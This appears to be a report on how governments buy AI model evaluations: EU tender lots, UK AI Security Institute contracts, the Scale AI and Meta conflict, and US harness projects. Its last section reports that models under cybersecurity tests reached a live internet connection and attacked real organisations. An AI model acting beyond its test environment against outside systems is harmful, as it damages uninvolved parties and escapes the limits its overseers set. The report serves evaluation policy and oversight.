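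Overlap also limits how the Commission can use one supplier to check another. FAR.AI would be a poor choice to check the Lot 4 leader's work because the leader pays it. The leader would also be a poor choice to check Lot 1, since a harsh report could damage its relationship with its subcontractor. In a small field, organisations that do not work together now may also hope to later.

SecureBio also had an earlier contract with CAISI, the American government's testing body. This experience is useful, but agreement between two governments' evaluations is weaker evidence if the same people designed both.

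The lots also have to fit together technically. SecureBio plans to build infrastructure for biological tests, while the Lot 6 contractor builds software for testing agents. Some duplication may be harmless, because a set of written questions doesn't need the same software as a test in which a model operates a computer. But if the risk contractors each build agent tests on their own software, the Commission could end up maintaining several systems that only their makers fully understand.

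If they all have to use the Lot 6 software instead, a delay in the smallest lot could hold up the other five. The Commission could reduce both problems by publishing a common format for test tasks and records at the start. Each contractor could then write tests before the software was ready, and the Commission could later replace the software without rewriting the tests.

### Tests that are private to the Commission

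The main reason to keep a test private is that it loses value once developers have seen it. The questions may enter a model's training data, or a developer may train the model on similar ones. The score is then no longer a good guide to how the model would handle new problems. A test about weapons may also contain information that nobody should publish.

However, a contractor could keep a test secret for the Commission but retain the rights to it. The Commission might then have to pay for permission to give the test to the next supplier, much as Britain's tax authority paid Accenture for the National Insurance system. Even full legal ownership helps little if the contractor keeps the harness, the scoring instructions or the notes explaining why each question is there.

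SecureBio will contribute its Virology Capabilities Test, which it developed before the contract. This is quicker and cheaper than building a new one, and the Commission can compare new results with earlier ones. But SecureBio presumably keeps the rights to the test, so the Commission could lose that comparison when the contract ends. A licence that outlasts the contract would prevent this, and the best time to negotiate one is before the Commission starts using the test routinely.

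Using existing and private tests together can also help show whether a developer trained its model on the public questions. A much higher score on a public test than on a private one of similar difficulty may be a sign of this. The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard, which is another reason to measure human experts on both.

Keeping tests private also has drawbacks. A firm that writes a test for a single customer cannot spread the expense over other sales, so it will charge more or do less. Fewer people see a private test, so its mistakes can go unnoticed for longer. The contractor's staff will also remember what they wrote. If the contractor also advises AI developers, they could give away useful information without copying a question, because knowing which topics the Commission tests would help a developer prepare.

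The Commission will find it hardest to keep its test questions secret when it acts on a result. A developer told to restrict its model will ask to see the evidence, and the Commission can hardly expect it to accept a score on questions it has never seen. Once the developer has the questions, they are of little use for testing its next model. The Commission therefore needs more questions than it uses in any one evaluation, so it can disclose some and keep others of the same kind secret. Ordering the extra questions at the start would be cheaper than commissioning replacements during a legal dispute.

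### Work the Commission orders later

The on-demand evaluations are sensible, because nobody in 2025 could describe the models of 2028, but they also leave the most room for disputes about price. The notice lists test development and complex evaluations as separate tasks. If a new model uses tools that a test wasn't designed to handle, the contractor can argue that adapting the test is extra work, and the Commission can argue that it has already paid for a working test.

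Skewed bidding is another risk. In the invented example below, two firms bid for a lot worth €1.8 million. The Commission expects to order 200 days of extra work, but bidder A correctly expects the Commission to need 400.

| | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the fixed tasks | €0.9 million | €1.2 million |
| Price of a day's extra work | €2,000 | €1,000 |
| Total with 200 extra days | €1.3 million | €1.4 million |
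| Total with 400 extra days | €1.7 million | €1.6 million |
| Extra days available for €1.8 million | 450 | 600 |

If the Commission compared only the totals for 200 days, it would choose bidder A and pay €100,000 more than necessary. If €1.8 million is a firm limit, it caps the overspending, but the Commission gets 150 fewer days for its money. The Commission can protect itself by comparing bids at several quantities of extra work. A published price per day does not fix the price of a study, however, because the contractor still estimates how many days the study will take.

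A bidder in this market might also bid low to gain influence. SamuelK urged AI safety organisations to win EU contracts partly to gain the influence "to shape AI in Europe". A nonprofit with generous donors might accept a loss for that reason and never try to recover it. Economists would not call this low-balling, and the Commission would get a bargain for a while. But the quality of the work would depend on the donors' continued interest, and a commercial rival that could not match the price might leave the market before the next tender.

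The briefings give the contractor a reason to recommend too much work, because it tells the Commission which new dangers deserve attention and can then earn money by testing for them. It may do so without being dishonest, since specialists tend to think their own subject important. The AI Office needs staff who can judge such advice, or at least a second opinion before it orders an expensive study.

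In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts in the AI Office to strengthen enforcement of the Act. It expects to fill them during 2027. The posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, so only some of the recruits will be able to question a contractor about its elicitation. They will also arrive at least a year after the Lot 1 and Lot 5 contracts began, when much of the work on risk models and thresholds may already be finished.

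## The UK AI Security Institute: buying in a market with few suppliers

The UK AI Security Institute uses its own staff to test models, but it pays outside firms for much of what the tests need, including tasks, simulated computer networks and study participants. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signs the contracts and publishes notices about them. The institute has bought piece by piece, often for less than £1 million at a time, whereas the European Commission used six lots.

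### Eighteen bids for one contract

In July 2025 the institute hired Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, as its "Research and Evals Partner" for cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) values the contract at £5 million but does not give its duration. It also shows that 18 organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized.

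DSIT invited bids through RM6200, a government purchasing system for AI, but the notice is easy to misread because DSIT used the category for contracts awarded without a published call for competition. Such a system is a list of approved suppliers that others can apply to join, and a department can hold a competition among the suppliers on the list without advertising it more widely.

Quality counted for 70 percent of the marks, price for 20 and social value for 10. Suppose the lowest bidder gets all 20 price marks and the others get marks in proportion. A firm that bids a fifth less than its rival gains only four marks, which the rival can recover by earning four more marks for quality, about 6 percent of those available. Firms therefore have less reason to underbid than in a contest decided mainly on price.

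DSIT had first estimated the contract at £2.5 million and did not explain why the value doubled. It may have expanded the work, or the estimate may have covered only part of the work. If DSIT gave potential bidders the lower figure, some firms that did not bid might have competed for a contract worth twice as much.

Rethink Priorities was already a supplier. According to a DSIT notice of October 2025, it had held a £545,000 contract since December 2024 to build "capture the flag" tests, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. The firm won a second contract, nine times as large, when the first still had three months left.

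Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI safeguards, had followed a similar path. DSIT gave it £128,770 of work without competition in January 2024, then a £440,000 contract that began in June and involved "building on our existing work", according to DSIT's notice of August 2024. Trying out a supplier on a small job first may be sensible, but if small jobs regularly lead to large ones, a firm can afford to lose money on the small job.

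### Where bidders are scarce

Other contracts attracted fewer bidders. Three firms bid to write and grade questions on chemistry and biology, and Deloitte won, according to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025). Only two bid to find participants for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, and DSIT awarded that contract to Prolific (DSIT, 2025).

How scarce suppliers are therefore depends on the type of work. The bid counts do not show how many bidders could have done the job well, and a buyer with 18 bids may have only two or three good ones.

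This table lists institute contracts from notices published in 2025 and 2026. It is probably incomplete.

| Supplier | Work | Value | Length | Route | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Cyber and autonomy research and tests | £5,000,000 | Not stated | Purchasing system | 18 |
| Prolific | Participants for human studies | £5,000,000 | Not stated | Purchasing system | 2 |
| Frontier Economics | Research and analysis on request | £3,000,000 | 2 years | Two-stage competition | Not stated |
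| SpecOpsInc | Simulated company networks | £999,600 | 7 weeks | Purchasing system | Not stated |
| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tests | £950,000 | Not stated | Open competition | 3 |
| Mila | International AI Safety Report | £720,000 | 10 months | Direct award | None invited |
| Hack The Box | Simulated infrastructure networks | £590,500 | 6 months | Purchasing system | Not stated |
| RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks in infrastructure | £348,959 | 6 months | Purchasing system | Not stated |
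| SaferAI | Review of risk-assessment methods | £63,543 | Not stated | Direct award | 1 |
| Avella Security | Security and programme support | Not stated | Short-term | Direct award | Not stated |

Mila and SaferAI received about 5 percent of the money in the table. The true share awarded without competition could be higher, because a department can also buy directly through a purchasing system. Without a bid count, a reader cannot tell whether Hack The Box, for example, faced any other bidders.

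Some notices also came too late to help competitors. In October 2024, DSIT hired Smarter Society for £2.3 million to run a fund that would buy outside evaluations and "massively increase" the institute's stock of them. It published the notice in October 2025, six months after the contract ended. The institute has since offered Challenge Fund grants of £50,000 to £200,000, which may help new organisations gain the experience they need to bid.

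### When the law allows a direct award

The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, generally requires competition for public contracts above a set value. A buyer can make a direct award, a contract given to one supplier without a competition, only on a ground listed in the Act, such as extreme urgency.

Paragraph 6 of the Act's Schedule 5 also lets a buyer award a contract without competition when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work and the buyer has no reasonable alternative. Paragraph 7 lets a buyer order more from its existing supplier if a different supplier's work would be different from or incompatible with what the buyer already has, and would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties". Stotles' *Service of a cyber security expert (Amended)*, a tender website's copy of a DSIT notice, quotes this test.

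Lock-in can therefore become a legal reason to avoid competition. UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder, kept a cybersecurity supplier under paragraph 6 because a change "would invalidate existing data". A government with several years of results from a single AI evaluator could make the same argument. Its argument would be stronger the less it had done to keep those results comparable with another firm's.

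Before making a direct award under the Act, the buyer must publish a transparency notice that names the supplier and gives the justification. The notice lets a rival object before the buyer signs, though it does not invite bids. The buyer then publishes an award notice and normally waits at least eight working days, the standstill period, before signing. If someone brings a legal claim during that period, the buyer normally cannot sign until a court allows it.

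On 23 April, DSIT published *International Resource* (2025), its transparency notice for the award to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. It announced the award on 19 May and could sign the contract from 2 June.

Rivals had much less time to object when DSIT awarded the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's centre for measurement science, a £10.5 million contract to develop ways of testing AI over four years. The contract was for DSIT rather than the institute. DSIT published the transparency notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), at 10:39 on 7 January and the award notice 31 minutes later. That left rivals hardly any time to change the decision by writing to officials, though they could still have brought a claim before DSIT signed the contract on 21 January.

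Contracts bought through RM6200 follow the older Public Contracts Regulations 2015, because the government set up the system before the Act took effect. Very small contracts are also exempt from many of the Act's rules.

### Three suppliers without competition

In October 2025 DSIT paid £63,542.92 to SaferAI, a French organisation in the EU's Lot 1 consortium, to review the institute's methods of assessing risk. DSIT received one tender and justified the award by an "absence of competition for technical reason", without giving the reason (DSIT, 2025). It published the notice on the day it concluded the contract. The Act probably did not require a transparency notice, since UK Research and Innovation classed a larger contract of its own, worth £135,720, as below the threshold.

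A direct award makes financial sense for such a small job. If competition had lowered the price by 10 percent, DSIT would have saved about £6,400, and officials and bidders could easily have spent more than that on the bidding process. The choice of reviewer is a greater concern than the price. The institute's department chose and paid the organisation that would judge the institute's methods, much as factories in Gujarat chose their pollution auditors. There is no evidence that this affected the review, but a fuller justification would have helped outsiders trust it.

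DSIT explained the Mila award in much more detail. Mila had helped to deliver the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report, which its founder, Yoshua Bengio, chaired. Ministers had reappointed Bengio, and DSIT argued that the writers had to be accountable to him and that this was possible only if his organisation hired them. It also cited Mila's expertise. The contract was for a report about AI risks rather than an evaluation of a model.

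DSIT's argument is plausible but not conclusive, because another organisation could have employed the writers under a contract that gave Bengio authority over their work. DSIT also relied on the legal ground for extending an existing supplier's work, but did not describe any incompatibility that a new supplier would cause. By reappointing Bengio as chair, ministers had in practice also chosen the supplier.

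DSIT bought support services from Avella Security, and these contracts show how one continuation can lead to another. In October 2025 DSIT extended the firm's cybersecurity work while the firm passed its knowledge to a permanent employee. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for smaller contracts, gives a value of £98,736, while Stotles gives £164,560 for what seems to be the same award after an amendment. The first figure is £82,280 plus 20 percent VAT, and the second is twice £82,280, so the contract's value before VAT probably doubled. DSIT published the amended notice late, after what it called an administrative oversight.

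Those notices do not name the institute, but in June 2026 DSIT (2026) gave Avella another short contract for work there, this time citing the need for "immediate continuity". Training a permanent employee was a good way for the institute to end its dependence on the firm, but either the training did not work or the institute needed the firm for something else.

#### Speed, expertise and price

The institute's record gives only limited support to the usual argument for direct awards, that they save time. Mila's directly awarded contract could start 41 days after the transparency notice. RAND Europe started 31 days after bids closed in a purchasing-system procedure, and Frontier Economics also took 31 days, after a two-stage competition. The two competitive figures leave out the weeks needed to write and answer a tender, so a direct award is still faster overall, but perhaps by weeks rather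 than months.

Rare expertise is a better reason to approach only one firm. In January 2024 DSIT hired Gryphon Scientific for £267,618 of research to support the institute's programmes. DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024) justifies the award by stating that no other firm could provide the research. Such a claim can be true when a field is new and become false within a year, so the buyer should check it again before each renewal. Secrecy can also justify approaching one firm, since every bidder that sees a sensitive task could leak it. DSIT did not give this reason for any of these awards.

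Without rival bids, the buyer has little idea whether the price is fair. The chosen supplier also gains experience that makes it look like the only candidate next time. Even a competition can favour such a supplier. For its £3 million contract with Frontier Economics, DSIT (2025) wanted a firm "who has built up the domain knowledge about AISI's work", which a newcomer would struggle to match.

In January 2025 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, proposed a three-year, £19.5 million framework of approved suppliers for evaluations, red-teaming and human studies. The plan might have combined speed with competition. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) gave May 2025 as the expected tender date, but no tender appears to have followed.

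### What RAND Europe agreed to

DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025) is the institute's contract with RAND Europe, a research organisation, to develop ways of monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure. The work involves no model testing, but the institute bought it through the same purchasing system it used for several of its evaluation contracts.

RAND's tender forms part of the contract, so the institute can hold RAND to the promises in it. The Department for Work and Pensions, by contrast, did not treat the promises in Atos's bid as binding. The institute owns the intellectual property in everything RAND delivers and pays RAND in stages as it delivers five pieces of work. The contract does not provide for service credits. RAND must arrange an independent quality check, for instance by an academic, but it can choose the checker.

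RAND also had 30 days to write an exit plan of no more than two pages, setting out the agreed steps for handing over the work. Two pages is probably enough for a study that ends in a report and guidance. An evaluator that runs a harness, holds secret tasks and has access to unreleased models would need a much longer plan.

The specification set a maximum budget of £350,000, and DSIT agreed a price of £348,959, or 99.7 percent of the maximum (DSIT, 2026). A bidder that knows the budget has little reason to ask for much less unless it expects a rival to. The specification is also unclear about who pays for overruns, because one paragraph provides for payment by time and materials and another for a fixed price.

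### Inspect as a shared harness

Inspect is the institute's own open-source harness. An Inspect task combines a set of problems, a method for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect connects the task to a model and records each attempt in a standard log. Another organisation can therefore run the same task on its own computers, or on a different model, without rewriting it.

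The institute has required suppliers to build for its own platform. DSIT's notice of March 2025 required Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training firm, to build simulated infrastructure networks "compatible with our platform, Inspect". The firm also had to supply a working solution to each task, an automated grader and results from people who had tried the tasks. It could not test the tasks on any model whose use is logged, presumably to keep developers from seeing them. DSIT set almost the same terms for SpecOpsInc's simulated company networks.

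With these materials, a new supplier could load the tasks and run the solutions to check that the networks still worked. It could then retest a model that the previous supplier had tested. If the scores matched, the government could keep comparing new results with old ones. In the earlier example of low-balling, this would reduce the newcomer's start-up cost and the buyer's switching cost, so the incumbent would have less to gain from renewal.

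A shared harness also protects suppliers. Williamson's account of lock-in depends on investments that lose their value outside one relationship, but engineers who learn Inspect can use it for other customers. Firms can also practise with it before they bid. Because the institute controls Inspect, no supplier can charge the institute for continued use of it, whereas Accenture did charge for continued use of Britain's National Insurance system.

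However, much of an evaluator's work does not transfer with the tasks. DSIT did not ask Hack The Box or SpecOpsInc to build an agent, the software that lets a model plan and use tools during a test. Whoever runs the test has to supply one, and a better agent can raise the score on an unchanged task. The supplied solution proves the task is possible, but not that the testers gave the model a fair chance. A new supplier should run the old agent to see whether the scores are comparable, and its own agent to look for abilities the old one did not reveal.

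Using Inspect does not give the buyer the right to reuse a supplier's tasks, and it does not secure access to models. A developer that gave the old supplier a model version without safeguards has no duty to give it to the new one, unless the government negotiated access in its own name. A fault in Inspect could also affect every supplier's results.

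## US defence and commerce agencies: conflicts of interest and government-owned tests

An evaluator's interests can change after a government chooses it. In June 2025 Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that two parts of the US government had chosen to help test such models. Scale mainly prepares training data for AI developers, for instance by paying people to label images or write example answers.

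### Scale AI's work for the government

In February 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hired Scale AI for one year to develop a way to test language models for military use. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* (2024), Scale would work with defence staff to write prompts and good answers, review them several times and hold them back as a test set. Officials could then run each new model on the set and record what it was suited to.

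In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI, authorised Scale AI as the first outside evaluator to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale's research lab would write the tests together, in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers could volunteer for testing and decide whether to share the results with the government, so they could withhold bad ones. Scale AI's announcement mentions no payment by the institute, so the agreement looks more like an endorsement than a purchase.

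Scale AI had commercial ties to developers long before Meta's investment. In its press release about the Pentagon contract, Scale claimed a "deep partnership with every major model builder" and listed Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among its customers. It had also adapted Meta's Llama model for military use as Defense Llama. So the government already had reason to ask how Scale would judge its customers' models.

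### Meta's stake and what followed

Meta paid about $14 billion for shares in Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). The shares carry no votes. The deal did not require a review by US antitrust regulators because it did not give Meta control, according to Godoy's *Meta’s US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships*. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said Meta would remain an ordinary customer with "no preferential access", according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

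Meta's shares in Scale are non-voting, which limits its power to give Scale orders. But Scale's managers might still want their largest investor's goodwill or more of its money.

OpenAI confirmed within days that it was phasing out its work with Scale, though Fortune (2025) reported that it had already begun to do so. Campaigners argued to the Federal Trade Commission that the deal had turned a neutral supplier into a "captive strategic asset" (Public Knowledge, *FTC Letter on Meta Scale transaction*, 2025). By late August Meta had hired heavily from Scale for its safety and evaluations team (Business Insider, *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team*, 2025). It is unclear whether these recruits had worked on government tests. If they had, they took knowledge of the tests to a developer, regardless of what Scale's managers promised about access.

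Searches found no public response to the stake from the Pentagon or the Commerce Department, and no account of what happened to the institute's joint tests with Scale after June 2025.

The Pentagon kept buying from Scale, signing a five-year agreement worth up to $100 million in September 2025. The first project, worth $40.7 million, was for preparing data, but the agreement also covered a platform for testing models, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the limit to $500 million. Kathryn Harris, who runs Scale's defence business, explains in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (2026) that any part of the department can now order any Scale product without a new competition. She presents this as an advantage and does not say how much of the money pays for testing.

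A military unit can therefore have Scale prepare its data, adapt a model on Scale's platform and test the model there too. This is convenient, but the same mistake can affect every stage. If Scale's staff mislabel a type of vehicle in both the training data and the test answers, a model that has learned the mistake will have its wrong answers scored as correct.

### Three kinds of conflict

A supplier has an organisational conflict of interest when its other business or its ownership could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchases, has long required officials to look for such conflicts before awarding a contract. The Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders, has sorted these conflicts into three kinds.

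*Biased ground rules* arise when a firm helps to write the requirements for a purchase and could then profit from them. In AI testing, a firm that sells a military language model might also set the pass mark for such models and choose tasks that its own model does well. The usual remedy is to bar the firm from the later competition. Scale came close to having this conflict. It said that the Pentagon's 2024 contract adopted Scale's testing methodology, and it later sold the Pentagon a platform for testing models. There is no evidence that Scale shaped the requirements to suit its products, but a rival with a different method would have been at a disadvantage.

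*Unequal access to information* means that a firm learns something in one government job that helps it, or a related company, in another. An evaluator may see a developer's unreleased model, or know the questions the government will use to test everyone. A competing developer that part-owns the evaluator could gain from either. The buyer can often deal with this by separating the staff who hold the information from everyone else, restricting their computer access and making them sign confidentiality agreements. These measures are weaker when the staff can resign and join the part-owner.

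A firm has *impaired objectivity* when its judgement could affect its own interests, as when an evaluator tests the model of a company that owns half of it. The evaluator could also help its owner by being especially hard on a rival's model. Separating staff does little to prevent this, since the whole firm gains or loses from the result. It is safer to give the test to someone else. After June 2025, that would have meant excluding Scale from tests of Meta's models and probably from any ranking that included them.

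These categories of conflict come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation as it stood before the rewrite that President Trump ordered in April 2025. Agencies began using shorter replacement text the same year. The wording that applies may depend on the contract's date and the agency, so a buyer that wants a particular protection should write it into the contract.

The rewrite may matter little for Scale. *From Prototype to Production* (Harris, 2025) describes the September 2025 agreement as an "other transaction". Congress created this form of agreement so that agencies could work quickly with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation generally does not apply to it. Officials can still demand the same protection against conflicts of interest, but they have to negotiate it. The AI Safety Institute would also have had to negotiate any protection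 if, as seems likely, its agreement with Scale was not a purchase. Scale mentions no such terms in its announcements of either agreement.

### What a change-of-ownership clause would have added

The conflict rules mostly apply when a contract is awarded. If a supplier's owners change a year later, the government may learn of it from news reports rather than from the supplier. Under long-standing federal rules, a supplier needs the government's consent to transfer a contract to another company. A sale of the supplier's shares normally needs no consent, because the contract stays with the same company.

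A buyer can fill this gap with a clause that gives it rights when the supplier's ownership changes. The usual version would not have applied here because it requires someone to gain control of the supplier, and Meta did not. This table compares some possible triggers.

| The clause applies when | Would Meta's deal have triggered it? |
|---|---|
| Someone buys more than half of the shares | No, Meta bought 49 percent |
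| Someone gains control of the votes | No, the shares carry no votes |
| An AI developer buys 10 percent or more, with or without votes | Yes |
| A person named in the contract leaves to join an AI developer | Yes, if the contract named Wang |
| An AI developer provides more than a fifth of the supplier's revenue | Unknown |

The last trigger has nothing to do with ownership, but a large customer can influence an evaluator as much as a shareholder can.

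The clause also has to give the buyer useful ways to respond. It could require the supplier to report the deal as soon as the law allows and to propose a plan for managing the conflict within a few weeks. Meanwhile, the buyer could stop sending the supplier new test questions or unreleased models. If the plan was inadequate, the buyer could take back its tests and end the contract without paying compensation. Automatic termination would be too harsh, because evaluators need investors and a small stake might do no harm.

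Such a clause would have helped the institute more than the Pentagon. The Pentagon's one-year testing contract with Scale should have ended by early 2025 unless the Pentagon extended it, so only a clause that outlasted the contract could have protected the test set that Scale had helped to write. The institute's agreement was four months old when Meta bought its stake in Scale, so the clause could have forced the institute to decide publicly whether Scale was still a suitable evaluator.

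A change-of-ownership clause would have made no difference to the September 2025 agreement, because the Pentagon signed it three months after Meta bought its stake in Scale, when the stake was common knowledge. The Pentagon needed an ordinary check for conflicts of interest and a rule on which models could be evaluated with Scale's tools alone. The clause would have been useful for any later change in Meta's stake, such as a purchase of the remaining 51 percent.

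### Mystic Depot

An evaluator with a conflict of interest is easier to replace if the government owns the tests and the harness. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a harness and a set of benchmarks under the name Mystic Depot. Its partner was the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Eighteen months earlier, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) had already discussed a test harness for the Defense Department.

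The new harness must connect to any AI system, run the tests, score them and report the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) lists the main requirements. The harness must work on ordinary networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. It must take in new models automatically and attack them with hostile prompts. It must also simulate poor connections, because a model that works well in an office may fail when a soldier's connection keeps dropping.

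The agencies also want to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. A model that scores well on its own can still slow the work down, for example if an analyst spends longer checking its summaries than she would have spent reading the documents.

For the benchmarks, the agencies wanted a method as well as a set of questions. A supplier must show how to identify what a mission requires, divide that into tasks that officials can measure, and write scoring rules. According to ExecutiveGov, it must also use open models, whose files anyone can download, to establish what counts as a fair score, and provide training materials. An open model is a good reference point because the government can keep a copy and run it again in five years. A developer may withdraw or change a model that it offers only over the internet, which would make old scores harder to interpret. The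 training materials should help the government's own staff, or another firm, write the next benchmark.

Peck quotes a requirement that the system give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". This rule covers the product and does not by itself stop a developer, or a company that a developer partly owns, from supplying the harness. A supplier could meet it at delivery and still favour one developer later, for instance by fixing connection faults for that developer's models first. The government could test for this by running the same model under two names and comparing the scores and how quickly the supplier fixes faults.

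The agencies call the criteria "government-defined", but a supplier could write benchmarks to the government's definition and keep the rights to the code. The published accounts do not include ownership terms. The UK AI Security Institute avoided this problem for its evaluation harness, Inspect, by developing it in-house and releasing it for free.

The Defense Innovation Unit used a commercial solutions opening, in which companies propose ways to solve a problem and the agency picks the most promising. This typically leads to a prototype agreement. If the prototype works and the agency chose it by competition, the Pentagon can normally move to full production without another competition. Scale's September 2025 agreement followed two and a half years of prototype agreements in much the same way. The government may therefore have rival offers only during the few weeks when companies compete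 for the prototype, so it should use that time to settle ownership, the price of later versions and the help it will get if it changes supplier.

Companies had 13 days to respond, compared with 46 for the European Commission's tender. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a first response to such an opening is usually brief. Even so, a short deadline favours firms that already know the Pentagon. Searches found no record of an award.

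Mystic Depot is mainly about whether AI systems work for the military and intelligence agencies that will use them. Only parts of it, such as the hostile prompts, concern safety as the European and British contracts use the term. The Pentagon's leaders are also pressing the department to adopt AI faster. Officials may therefore prefer a harness that lets them approve models quickly, and rules about suppliers' conflicts of interest do not deal with that preference.

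### What the Commerce Department buys

The Commerce Department has bought expertise and computing separately. Its AI centre, CAISI, contracted SecureBio for biological evaluations, as the European Commission did. Both may therefore be paying the firm to develop similar tests. They could save money by agreeing to share the tests they have paid for, provided neither has given up the right to do so. SecureBio's announcement gives neither the value nor the terms of the American contract.

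CAISI also needs somewhere to run the models it tests, and the largest open models need more computing power than most organisations have. Early in 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a notice to find out which companies could host open models for it. Hansen reports that NIST wanted companies that could set up newly released models quickly, provide accurate results, handle sudden increases in use and keep none of the data. NIST planned to ask for prices by the end of March and possibly award a contract by the end of June.

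The condition on data protects the test questions, which CAISI has to send to the host's computers to test a model. A host that kept them could leak them or pass them to a developer for training. Some large hosting companies also develop models, so this is a case of unequal access to information.

CAISI cannot easily verify that a host has deleted the data. It could plant a few invented facts in its questions and check whether later models reproduce them, but this would only detect a leak if the leaked questions had been used to train a model. CAISI also needs to keep its own full record of each test, because it will not be able to get one from the host afterwards.

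The demand for accurate results addresses a different danger. A host can save money by running a compressed version of a model, which needs less memory but can make more mistakes, so CAISI might underestimate what the original can do. Hart and colleagues describe this kind of hidden cost cut, but this one is unusually easy to catch. CAISI can run the original files on a few of its own computers, test them with a sample of the questions, and compare the answers.

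A hosting company should also be easy to replace, because other companies can download the same model and CAISI keeps the tests and the results. NIST was considering whether to reserve the competition for small businesses. This might exclude some of the hosts that develop models themselves, but it could also leave NIST with fewer firms able to run the largest models.

CAISI also works with outside organisations without buying from them. NIST's *Announcement* describes a research agreement that CAISI signed with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computation between organisations, to work on secure evaluations. If this works, a developer might let CAISI test a model without handing it over, and CAISI might not have to reveal its questions. According to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, NIST launched its own AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026,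 which will grade models in selected areas on data that others do not have. Ownership is clear when NIST runs a test on its own data, but NIST then has to pay for enough staff to keep the test up to date.

### Research centres that cannot work for developers

The government could also give the work to organisations that are not allowed to take developers' money. The United States has about 40 federally funded research and development centres, including Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Universities, nonprofits and companies run these centres for a government sponsor. Each centre's sponsoring agreement restricts its work for anyone else, and in return the centre gets steady funding and unusual access to government information.

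The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using these centres to check the government's own AI testing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model scores high enough, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to selected partners. Taking part is voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint research centres as independent assessors, and the agencies would keep the final decision.

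There is a strong case that such a centre is independent of AI developers. It cannot sell services to Meta or OpenAI, so it has no sale to lose by giving their models a bad report, and neither company can buy a stake in it. The sponsor pays, much as a central pool paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat. The weak point is that the restriction may not cover the rest of the organisation that runs the centre. A university can take research money from an AI developer in one department while it runs a centre in another.

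Independence from the government is more doubtful. The Defense Department includes the NSA and also sponsors the centres that the proposal names. The federation counts the centres' existing work with the agencies as an advantage. That work means they have clearances and know the subject, but they would be criticising part of the department that decides on their funding. A centre with a different sponsor, such as the Department of Energy, might find it easier to criticise the NSA.

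The federation concedes that another assessor takes time and money, but calls the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure buildings. It gives no figures for cost or speed. Using existing centres reduces the start-up cost, but experts who test AI models would have to set aside their present work. Congress has also long limited the staff time that the Defense Department may buy from its centres, so a large testing programme could displace other research.

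How much time the centres add depends on what they check. If they review the benchmark before the government uses it, the review uses none of the 30 days. If they repeat the tests on each model, they have to share the 30 days with the agencies, and careful elicitation could use up much of that time.

The government would also come to depend on the centres. It awards them work without competition, under sponsoring agreements that last up to five years and can be renewed after a review. The government wants a long relationship so that staff get to know its problems, but this also makes a centre hard to replace. It usually pays a centre its costs plus at most a modest fee, so the centre has little reason to cut elicitation short, but also little reason to work quickly or keep costs down.

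I think the centres would be more useful as checkers than as the main evaluators. Suppose a private evaluation costs $1 million and the same work at a centre costs $1.5 million. If the centres did ten evaluations, the government would pay $15 million. If private firms did all ten and the centres repeated two, chosen at random, it would pay $13 million. The saving is small, but the centres would need only a fifth of the staff time, and the government would have at least two organisations that could do the work. It could then move a test to a centre if a private evaluator changed owners.

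## Irregular's test environments in 2026: one fault across many customers

An evaluator with no conflict of interest can still do harm if its test environments are faulty. In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the developers had ordered from the same firm, Irregular. The firm has offices in Israel and the United States and measures how well unreleased models can carry out cyberattacks.

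### How the tests reached outside systems

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises on simulated networks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test computers had a live connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company had noticed the connection.

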